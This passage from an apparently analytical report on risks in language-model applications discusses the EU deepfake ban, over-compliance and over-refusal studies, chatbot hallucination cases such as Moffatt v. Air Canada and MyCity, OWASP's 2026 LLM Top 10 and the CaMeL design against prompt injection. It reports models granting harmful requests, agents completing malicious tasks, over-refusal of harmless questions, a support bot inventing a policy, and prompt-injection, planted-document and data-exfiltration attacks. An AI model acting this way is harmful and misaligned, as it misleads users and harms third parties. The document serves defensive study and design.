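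The regulation's explanatory text excludes realistic, partly nude images from the ban if no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexual activity. This would leave out many pictures of adults in swimwear. The gap matters for the Grok case because, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, such pictures were among those that led to the ban. They may still be illegal under other laws.

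When a system is embedded in a very large platform, the Commission enforces the ban, starting with the platform's DSA risk assessment. X's assessment left out Grok. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate on its own, but enforcement works better when platforms' risk assessments are complete.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small business. An "undressing" website with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular such sites in the EU were still reachable, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for acting against them.

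The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps out of their stores, search results and platforms. This may affect small sites more than fines would. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Two names for one drug

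Over-compliance is less obvious when a model accepts a false premise. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When helpfulness backfires*, using medicines that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (known in Britain as paracetamol). Each request claimed that one product had new side effects and asked the model to write a note advising people to take the other instead, although both were the same drug. A reader who followed the note would get the same side effects, and one who already had the second product at home might take a double dose.

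The five models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They could match the brand names to the generic names, so they had the knowledge to reject the request. The three GPT models wrote the note every time.

The researchers then tried adding explicit permission to refuse illogical requests to the prompt, and an instruction to recall what the model knew about the drugs before answering. Combining the two worked best, and GPT models refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. One of the Llama models sometimes refused without a proper explanation, which is less useful because the user still believes that there are two drugs.

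The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models (trained them further) on examples of such requests paired with suitable refusals. These models rejected 99% to 100% of the false requests, and their scores on ten general and medical knowledge tests barely changed. Those scores are limited evidence that the models stayed useful, since a model can pass a medical exam and still refuse to write a genuine safety notice. The researchers tested only a small set of legitimate requests.

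The effect of the prompt is encouraging for operators, who can usually edit a system prompt but not retrain a model. Such instructions are weak protection against a persistent attacker, but a nurse who has mixed up two drug names isn't trying to bypass them, so a 94% success rate is much more useful here.

A hospital could also check the drug names with ordinary code. Its server would look up both drugs in a medicines database and, if they had the same active ingredient, warn the user regardless of what the model wrote. This check catches only errors that somebody anticipated, so it would miss a request based on a false claim about how a drug works.

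All five models are old now, so the 100% rate may not apply to current ones. An operator could easily repeat the experiment with 50 such requests from its own field.

### Harmful tasks with several steps

An agent can over-comply through actions as well as words. The first widely used test of this was *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), with 110 malicious tasks in categories such as fraud and harassment. The agent had simulated tools and typically had to use several in sequence, for example to find a person's details and then write and send a message. The score measured how much of the task the agent completed, so an agent that agreed but failed halfway got only partial credit. Each malicious task had a harmless counterpart with similar steps, which helps distinguish an agent that refuses from one that can't do the work.

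With no jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the malicious tasks and scored 82%. GPT-4o refused about half and scored 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. These models could recognise a scam, and the differences between them probably reflect how each developer trained its model to refuse.

A 2026 result suggests that the problem has moved to requests that look legitimate. In a fraud-investigation test by Stettler and colleagues, the request included a forbidden export of personal data, and the five models other than Claude Opus 4.7 together passed only 2 of 50 runs. These results aren't directly comparable with the AgentHarm scores, because the tasks differ and the newer test is much smaller. Most AgentHarm tasks would be wrong for anyone, whereas exporting a personnel file is routine for some employees and forbidden to others. A developer can't train a model to know which employee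 is asking, so the operator has to make the export tool check whether that employee has permission.

### Refusing too much

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which an application turns down a legitimate request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured it in *XSTest* with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its developer's default system prompt and 14% without it. The model is old by current standards, but the comparison shows that an operator can cause much of the over-refusal with one cautious paragraph in the system prompt.

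Over-refusal also harms people, though they are harder to count. A patient who can't get an answer about her dose may guess. The EU regulation lists virtual clothes fitting and medical simulations, including mammograms, as uses that the ban should not affect. A filter that blocked every unclothed body would also block the medical simulations.

An invented example shows why an operator should report both errors. A medical information service receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 deserve a refusal and 900 an answer. It compares four versions of its assistant:

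| Version | Harmful requests granted (of 100) | Legitimate requests refused (of 900) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 |
| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 900 (100%) | 100 |
| Strict | 5 (5%) | 180 (20%) | 815 |
| Targeted | 10 (10%) | 18 (2%) | 972 |

Someone who looked only at harmful requests would rank the version that refuses everything first and the strict version second. Ranking by the share of correct decisions would instead put the version that answers everything above the strict one, because most requests are legitimate.

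With both rates, the operator can calculate when the strict version is better than the targeted one. The strict version stops 5 more harmful requests but refuses 162 more legitimate ones, so it is better only if granting a harmful request does more than about 32 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal (162 ÷ 5). For sexual images of children, the damage is far greater than that, so a photo editor should accept many needless refusals. For questions about cough medicine, the targeted version looks better.

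### What the developer and the operator should each do

The EU regulation lists safeguards for image systems without assigning each one to a company. Most of them are naturally the responsibility of whichever company can implement them.

| Control | Natural owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing abuse material from training data | Developer | Only the developer has the data |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests and correct false premises | Developer | It changes the model itself |
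| Permission to refuse, in the system prompt | Operator | The operator writes the prompt |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Both | A developer can supply a filter; the operator has to turn it on and test it |
| Whose photographs or records a user can bring in | Operator | It is a product feature |
| Whether output appears in public, and how fast | Operator | It is a product feature |
| Limits on use, a way to report harm, removal of published output | Operator | They need accounts, staff and logs |

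At X, the developer and the operator were closely linked companies, so neither could plausibly blame the other. More often the two are unrelated. An operator that buys access to another company's image model can't clean the training data, but it can decide not to offer edits of strangers' photographs. The developer can't tell that a customer has connected the model to a public account unless its terms require the customer to say so.

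A company that builds on another developer's model may still bear the legal duty itself. The EU ban applies to whoever puts the system on the market, and under the regulation the system and the model inside it may come from different companies. A small firm that builds a photo app on a rented model could therefore be the provider. Companies that only use a finished product also have duties. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the AI Act's separate transparency rules, notes that a company can count as a deployer without technical control of the system if it is responsible for deciding to use it and for how it is used.

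The operator should write this division of duties into its contract with the developer, including who tests for both kinds of error after an update and how quickly each side must act on a report. Otherwise, a new model version could start granting requests that the old one refused, and the operator might not find out until a victim reports it.

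## Hallucination as a business risk: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot's false answer can cost a company money even if nobody tricked the chatbot into giving it. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, a small claim over two airline tickets decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal.

### The question about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page on the subject, which stated that the policy did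 not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link beside them.

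### The decision and its limits

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online body in British Columbia that decides claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the tribunal decided the case on written evidence.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase is Rivers's summary, though later accounts, such as *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, attribute the separate-entity argument to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for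 everything on it.

He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things:

1. The company owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. It made an untrue or misleading statement. The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.
3. It was negligent. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
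4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. In effect, the airline had to give the discount that its chatbot had described. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The award appears to be C$10 too low because of an arithmetic error. The two fares add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36.)

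The order binds Air Canada, and Moffatt could enforce it through the Provincial Court, but it does not bind anyone deciding a later case. In a housing dispute, the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its previous decisions as persuasive but not binding. Rivers also left open whether contract terms could defeat a claim like Moffatt's, because Air Canada said its terms protected it but never produced them.

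The decision also does not establish how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may well have written the wrong sentence into a scripted reply. People still often cite the case as an AI hallucination, including an executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Whether the error came from a model or a script made no difference to Moffatt's claim, but it matters to an engineer, because checking a model's output does not catch an error in a script.

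### From the fare policy to the booking

Suppose an airline now runs a chatbot that uses a language model and document search. Its fare policy influences a customer's decision by this route:

1. Staff set the policy and publish it on a web page.
2. A program copies the page into the document store.
3. A customer asks a question, and the search picks out passages.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. The server displays it.
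6. The customer decides to book, and pays.
7. Weeks later, an employee compares her refund claim with the policy.

A false statement can arise at several points before the customer sees it:

| Fault | Example | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document (step 2) | The store has no page on bereavement fares, so the model writes a typical refund procedure | A fixed reply, or a transfer to staff, when the search finds nothing relevant |
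| Wrong passage (step 3) | The search returns the 90-day rule for a different kind of refund | A subject label on each policy page, which code compares with the question |
| Unsupported generation (step 4) | The model has the right page but adds a deadline that isn't on it | A comparison of the reply with the page |
| No check before display (step 5) | Any of these errors goes straight to the customer | A server that holds back replies that fail the comparison |

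In this example, the customer asked an honest question and the company supplied the policy. The model generated the damaging text, which the airline's server sent to the customer's screen. The model needed no access to tools or private records. The harm occurred when the customer paid at step 6, where the airline's systems would show only an ordinary sale. If the server had displayed the approved paragraph on bereavement fares instead of a generated answer, the customer would have known to apply before the trip.

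### An invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's programming assistant, found that switching between devices logged them out. Some asked customer support and got an email from "Sam", who said this was deliberate because Cursor was designed for one device per subscription "as a core security feature", according to the message quoted by eWeek.

Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. The story spread among developers, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and wrote that customers could use several machines. A security update had caused the logouts. The company refunded affected users and began labelling support replies written by AI.

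The bot most likely failed because a document was missing. The bug was new and had no help article, so the bot probably had nothing to retrieve that explained the logouts, and the model made up a plausible reason. Passing questions without a matching article to an employee might have prevented the email. Labelling the answer as written by a bot would not have helped, since the customer still wouldn't know that the policy was invented.

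### MyCity

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes tests of the chatbot by its reporters and the news site THE CITY in 2024. The chatbot told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to state the minimum wage correctly.

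New York City knew about the risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the commissioner whose department worked on the city's chatbot, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government".

After the first report, the city improved some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and warned users not to treat its replies as legal advice. It kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirms that he kept his promise to scrap it.

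A wrong answer from MyCity could hurt people who never used it. If a restaurant owner followed the advice on tips, her waiters would lose pay, and she might be fined. The city should therefore have listed workers and tenants in a threat model as people to protect, although neither would appear on a data-flow diagram of the chatbot.

### Two publishers against Google

A false statement can also be about a company outside the conversation. Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. A Munich court found that Google's system had confused them with other, disreputable companies (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the summaries (ASIS International, 2026).

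On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the facts of the case as ordinary but its theory of liability as unusual. German courts had long held search engines liable only after somebody notified them of an obvious violation, but this court held Google directly liable because it regarded the AI Overview as Google's own content. Google could have to pay up to €250,000 each time it repeats the overview's claims (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026). In mid-June Google was preparing to appeal, so a higher court may still reject the theory.

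The publishers never accepted Google's terms of use and could not have checked an answer that a stranger was reading, so Google has to provide the controls. Its code could use an address or registration number to check that each source is about the company in the query, and staff could suppress a summary as soon as its subject complains.

### Whether an error without an adversary is a threat

Practitioners disagree about whether hallucination belongs in a threat model. GTKlondike left it out, as did Nagaraja and Bahsi, while Microsoft's guidance covers wrong answers that users accept.

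One argument for including hallucination in a threat model is that it puts the same assets at risk as an attack, and many of the same controls apply. In the kettle shop, an invented returns period costs the customer as much as a planted one, and the database field that keeps out a planted review also keeps out anything the model invents.

An adversary can also provoke the error. A dishonest customer could ask leading questions about late refunds until the assistant makes a mistake in her favour, then send the shop a screenshot of that one reply. If 1% of replies contained such a mistake and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give her a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^100). In a case like Moffatt's she would have to show that she had reasonably relied on the answer, which would be difficult after 99 correct ones. But the shop would need to have kept the log to prove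 that she had received those correct answers.

The argument against including hallucination in a threat model is that it confuses security with quality. Every application gives some wrong answers, and a threat model that listed them all would bury the few entries that an attacker could use. The two problems also need different measurements. An error that affects one honest question in 10,000 may be tolerable, but an attacker who knows which question triggers it can ask that question every time. A team that combined the two in one score might report that risk had fallen because the assistant now gets the opening hours right, even though the refund tool is as exposed as before. Security engineers are also the wrong people to judge whether a statement about fares is correct.

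The objection is a good reason to keep separate error rates and owners, but not to leave hallucination out of the threat model. A workable compromise is to include false statements that the company may have to honour or that could cause someone serious loss, and leave the rest to quality testing. For the shop, this would include false statements about refund terms and electrical safety, but not about a kettle's colour. The department that sets each policy should own the corresponding entry, since it will know when the policy changes.

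### How often answers lack support

These cases don't show how often chatbots are wrong, because the reports describe failures without counting all the answers. Two earlier experiments give only a partial answer. *PoisonedRAG* reports that PaLM 2 missed 17% to 30% of the questions before any text was planted, perhaps partly because of poor retrieval. In *ClashEval*, models sometimes kept a wrong answer even when given the right document.

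All of these models are old, and neither experiment used a company's policies. An operator would learn more from checking a random sample of its own assistant's replies against its documents. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of replies contain an unsupported statement, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99^300), so finding none in a sample of that size suggests a rate below roughly 1%. At 10,000 conversations a month, up to about 100 customers could still get a false answer. The operator should also repeat some questions, because the same question can get a correct answer one day and a false one the next.

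### Grounding checks

A grounding check compares a drafted reply with the retrieved documents before the customer sees it. Code or a model splits the reply into claims. A second model then checks whether the documents support each claim, and the server holds back any reply with an unsupported one. The server can have the model that drafted the reply write a new one, or pass the question to an employee. If an airline's chatbot drafted "you can apply after you travel" and the retrieved documents included the correct page, the check should find that the draft contradicts the page.

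The check tests only whether the documents support an answer, so a false answer can pass if the documents are wrong. If the airline changes its policy but leaves the old page in the document store, an answer that states the old rule will pass, and so will one based on a planted document. The check can also miss a harmful omission. The page fully supports "We offer reduced fares after a death in the family", but a customer who reads only that sentence may apply too late.

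The second model also misses some false claims and blocks some sound drafts. Suppose 300 of 10,000 drafts contain a false claim, and the check catches 90% of those but stops 5% of the sound ones. It would block 270 bad drafts and let 30 through. It would also block 485 of the 9,700 sound drafts, so almost two thirds of the blocked drafts would have been fine. If employees had to answer all 755 questions with blocked drafts, the operator might loosen the check to save their time, and more false answers would get through.

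### Fixed text for binding terms

When a customer asks about terms that a company may have to honour, the server can display a paragraph that a responsible employee has approved. The model then only identifies the subject of the question and doesn't write the answer. The web page and the chat should both take the paragraph from the same record, so that an update changes both. This would have removed the inconsistency at the centre of Moffatt's case, whatever kind of chatbot Air Canada used.

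Fixed text can still fail if the model picks the wrong paragraph, or if the server lets the model add an introduction that contradicts the approved wording. It also works poorly when several rules apply to a customer's situation. For example, someone who has flown out for a funeral but not yet flown home may need an employee to work out which part of the fare qualifies.

A company can decide in advance what to do when its chatbot gives a customer a false answer. If Air Canada had paid the C$650.88 when Moffatt first asked, it would have saved C$161.14 in interest and fees and avoided a lot of bad publicity. A shop could authorise its staff to honour any mistaken promise up to £100 if the log contains it. A dishonest customer might then profit by asking leading questions, so staff should read the whole conversation before they pay.

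### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is easy to add and may reduce how much people rely on an answer. A specific one beside the answer, such as "Only the fare page is binding", probably works better than a general warning at the start of the chat, because the customer can see where to look. In a negligent misrepresentation claim, such a warning might make reliance less reasonable, but Moffatt's case didn't test this. Rivers did reject the related argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The Munich court likewise rejected Google's argument that users can verify a summary themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

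Disclaimers also conflict with the purpose of a service such as MyCity. A restaurant owner asks the city's chatbot about tips so that she doesn't have to read the law, but if she heeds the warning to check every answer, she has to read it anyway. If she ignores the warning and acts on a wrong answer, her waiters still lose their tips.

### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A contract can't exclude this liability towards an injured person. According to the directive's explanatory text, in the Council of the European Union's version, a warning alone does not make a defective product safe.

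The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss. A patient injured by a hospital assistant's error could also claim the income she lost as a result. A passenger who only overpaid for a ticket could not use the directive, although she might have a claim under national contract or negligence law. Companies can't use it either, as Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* notes, so publishers in the position of the two in Munich would still have to rely on other laws.

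## Which threats occur most: OWASP's 2026 ranking and its incident data

Court decisions and researchers' demonstrations show how an application can fail, but not how often each kind of failure happens. In 2026 OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) tried to find out by comparing experts' opinions with a large collection of recorded incidents. OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Since 2023 it has published a similar list for applications built on language models, which developers and security teams use to decide what to check first. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that each entry describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and suggests controls.

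### The list of August 2026

The 2026 edition keeps the ten categories from 2025 but changes the rank of eight. The ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Invicti, 2026), a security vendor's summary. Most of the descriptions come from *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese IT site.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
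| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or passwords |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models, software packages or datasets from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training data or with stored documents |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use that stops the service or runs up the bill |
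| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output that a person or a program acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Recovery of instructions and other text hidden from the user |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Faults in document search, such as results that ignore permissions |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Unchecked output passed to a browser, database or other software |

Unbounded consumption rose furthest, mainly because voters had become more worried about cost. An attacker can send one cheap request that sets off long reasoning and dozens of tool calls, and the operator pays for all of it. A limit on the number of requests doesn't prevent this, so OWASP also recommends spending caps.

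Improper output handling fell furthest, although OWASP widened it to include chat windows that automatically load external images, the channel EchoLeak used. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped only because those above it had become more urgent. A rank only shows the order of the risks, so an entry can fall to tenth place while its risk stays the same or grows.

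In 2025, OWASP called hidden context exposure "system prompt leakage". The category now also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. This wider category fits real leaks better, since some of the 1,200 live applications also revealed tool names and parameters, which may help an attacker more than the wording of the instructions. OWASP treats exposure mainly as a way to strengthen other attacks. Its severity scale runs from informational to critical, which applies when the exposed text helps an attacker run code or steal data in bulk.

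### Votes and incidents

OWASP based every earlier edition on practitioners' votes. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to Steve Wilson, who founded the list, the project built classifiers that identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. The ranking excluded the other 1,075, about 14%.

The votes counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement, according to the passage quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

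Two invented categories show how a quarter of the weight can reverse an order. Suppose each category gets a score from 0 to 100 for its votes and another for its incidents:

combined score = 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents

| Category | Votes | Incidents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 45 + 5 = 50 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 37.5 + 22.5 = 60 |

B finishes 10 points ahead of A even though A led by 10 points among voters. B overtakes A whenever its lead on incidents is more than three times A's lead on votes. Incident scores can differ by at most 100 points, so they cannot reverse a lead of more than 33 points among voters.

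The weights can also decide first place. Suppose one category scored 95 on votes and 5 on incidents, and another scored 40 and 95. With votes weighted at 75%, the first would lead by 72.5 to 53.75. With equal weights, the second would lead by 67.5 to 50. OWASP's caution about a single year of data is reasonable, but a reader who trusts the incident data more could justify a rather different list.

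### Why prompt injection is missing from the incidents

Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked broadly the same in the votes and the incident data. The two rankings differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP calls this a "defense effect". It argues in its report that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is plausible, and a defence's success is no reason to remove it. But Invicti goes too far in saying that low counts mean the defences are working. A high count would also have supported ranking injection first, so the explanation needs evidence other than the count.

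Some evidence counts against it. Teams also work hard to protect personal data, yet sensitive information disclosure scored about as high on incidents as on votes. Defences inside models are also too weak to explain such a low count by themselves. Attackers got all 22 models in the 2025 agent competition to break their rules, and Wilson himself says that injection techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Controls outside the model may explain more, because an injection that can't reach a tool or private data rarely causes anything worth reporting.

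A proper test would compare similar applications with strong and weak defences. If OWASP is right, the weakly defended ones should have many successful attacks, and the logs of the well-defended ones should show many blocked attempts. If attempts were rare in both groups, a better explanation would be that few criminals have bothered with prompt injection so far, perhaps because stolen passwords are easier to use.

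Attacks can also succeed without being recorded. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers share, so they would not normally include a case in which a dishonest customer talks one shop's assistant into a refund. The shop also has little reason to publicise its loss. Leaks of personal data are more likely to be recorded, because many countries require companies to report them. Another reporting duty took effect in Europe in September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

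How incidents are classified may matter as much as how they are reported. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an OWASP diagram that sorts the ten entries into entry points, amplifiers and final impacts. Prompt injection is an entry point and sensitive information disclosure is an impact. EchoLeak involved both, so anyone who had to choose one heading for it could have chosen either. Incident reports tend to describe the damage in more detail than the cause, which would favour classifying incidents by impact.

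With invented numbers, these biases can turn the more common problem into the rarer one:

| | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share that somebody notices | 20% | 80% |
| Share of those that reach a public database | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those classified under this entry | 50% | 90% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 108 |

Here injection causes twice as many harmful events but has less than a tenth of the records. The real shares are unknown, so the incident data can't establish which threat occurs most. It also gives no rates, because nobody has counted the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

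### Why voters ranked misinformation low

Misinformation has the widest gap on the list between practitioners' ranking, which puts it near the bottom, and the incident data, where it is near the top. It moved up only two places, from ninth to seventh. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, suggests that security people are used to thinking about attackers and overlook failures that don't involve one. Some voters may also have thought false answers common and damaging but ranked them low because, like some threat modellers, they saw them as a quality problem rather than a security risk.

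Reporting habits probably inflate this count. Anyone who gets a false answer can post a screenshot, and journalists can test a public chatbot, as they did with MyCity. A made-up returns period isn't normally a software vulnerability, so most of these records presumably came from the AI-harm database. If OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might have ranked much lower.

A count of incidents doesn't include costs, so it doesn't show whether Mend.io is right to conclude from the incidents that the most expensive failures have no attacker. Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada and the many images from Grok's account could each be a single record.

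OWASP is still right to take misinformation more seriously than its voters did. Its concern now includes programs that act on false answers, as well as people who believe them because they sound fluent. In Invicti's example, a developer's assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the live system, it might try to fix the flaw by changing something that already worked.

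### Six threats and ten entries

The six threats from the earlier cases don't match OWASP's entries one to one, so the matches below are a judgement based on OWASP's definition of each risk. The 2026 ranks are in brackets.

| Threat | Closest entry | Other entries it can involve |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt disclosure | Hidden context exposure (8) | Sensitive information disclosure (2), if the prompt contains a key |
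| Retrieval override | Vector and embedding weaknesses (9) for a planted document; prompt injection (1) for a persuasive user | Data and model poisoning (5); misinformation (7) |
| Workflow bypass | Excessive agency (3) | Prompt injection (1) |
| Over-compliance | None | Excessive agency (3), if a tool acts; misinformation (7), if the model accepts a false premise |
| Data leakage | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Prompt injection (1), excessive agency (3), vector and embedding weaknesses (9), improper output handling (10) |
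| Harmful hallucination | Misinformation (7) | Excessive agency (3), if a tool acts on the false statement |

A planted kettle review that promises a 12-month returns period could come under four entries in OWASP's ranking. It tampers with stored documents, exploits the search and leads to a false answer, and if it also contains instructions, it is a prompt injection. If the shop gave each entry to a different team, each team might leave the review to another. The shop would do better to record the review as one threat in its own threat model and list all four entries beside it.

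Grok's image editor over-complied when X users openly asked it to undress people in photographs, doing what they asked. Infosecurity Magazine's description of prompt injection includes legitimate users whose input makes the model behave in unintended ways, but if that covers a plain request, it covers almost any request that an application should have refused. Excessive agency covers the automatic posting of the images but not their creation, which was harmful even in a private chat. A team that worked only from OWASP's list could fail to consider which open requests its product should refuse.

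OWASP also limits the list to models used as components of an application. It has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, which covers models that call tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger further actions. The kettle shop needs both lists because its assistant can pay refunds.

### What a general ranking can do for one application

The list is most useful as a check for omissions. At the German firm, someone comparing the diagram with the list would have noticed the categories that all three methods missed. The list also gives developers, managers and suppliers common names for the risks, and a small team can use it to argue for time or money.

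OWASP's ranking can't set the priorities of a particular product. If an assistant only answers questions from public help pages, it has no tools to misuse and few secrets to leak, so its main risk is probably a false answer, although misinformation is seventh on the list. Excessive agency should come first for the kettle shop's assistant with an unrestricted refund tool. A firm that installs models from public repositories has more reason to worry about its supply chain than one that rents a model from a large developer. The scoring methods used for the hospital assistant have faults, but they start from a diagram of one specific system.

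Giving an AI system more freedom can raise or lower risk, depending on the product. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects to the high rank of excessive agency because an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security faults. That might apply to a programming agent whose changes somebody tests before release, but it doesn't apply to the shop, where the freedom to pay larger refunds wouldn't help the assistant repair anything.

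Eric suggests first deciding which final impact would be worst for the system, then identifying the ways it could happen. He also read the recommended controls for all ten entries and found that six rely largely on the same few measures: minimal permissions, authorisation on the server and checks on output before other software uses it. The six are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and output handling. An operator that ranks controls instead of threats may therefore find that one change, such as limiting the order lookup to the logged-in customer, partly addresses several entries. The remaining four need other measures, such as checks on where models and documents came from, spending caps and verification of answers.

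The operator's own logs can supply figures that OWASP's incident data lacks. If the shop finds 3 wrongly paid refunds in 30,000 conversations, it knows the rate and cost of the errors it has detected. It should also count the refund requests that its code blocked. Many blocked requests and no known losses would suggest that the control is working, but zero for both might only mean that nobody has made a request it should block.

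## Separating instructions from data by design: CaMeL

Prompt injection, which heads OWASP's list, works because a model reads instructions and untrusted text as one sequence. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is a design for AI agents that uses ordinary program code to keep the two apart. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced it. An attacker can fool the models inside CaMeL as easily as any others, but the code around them limits what a fooled model can do.

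### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed for assistants with access to private data. A privileged model plans the work and requests tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds a program and a system of tags, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both explain:

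1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which sets out every step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores what they return in variables, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. When a step requires understanding some text, the program passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
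4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name.
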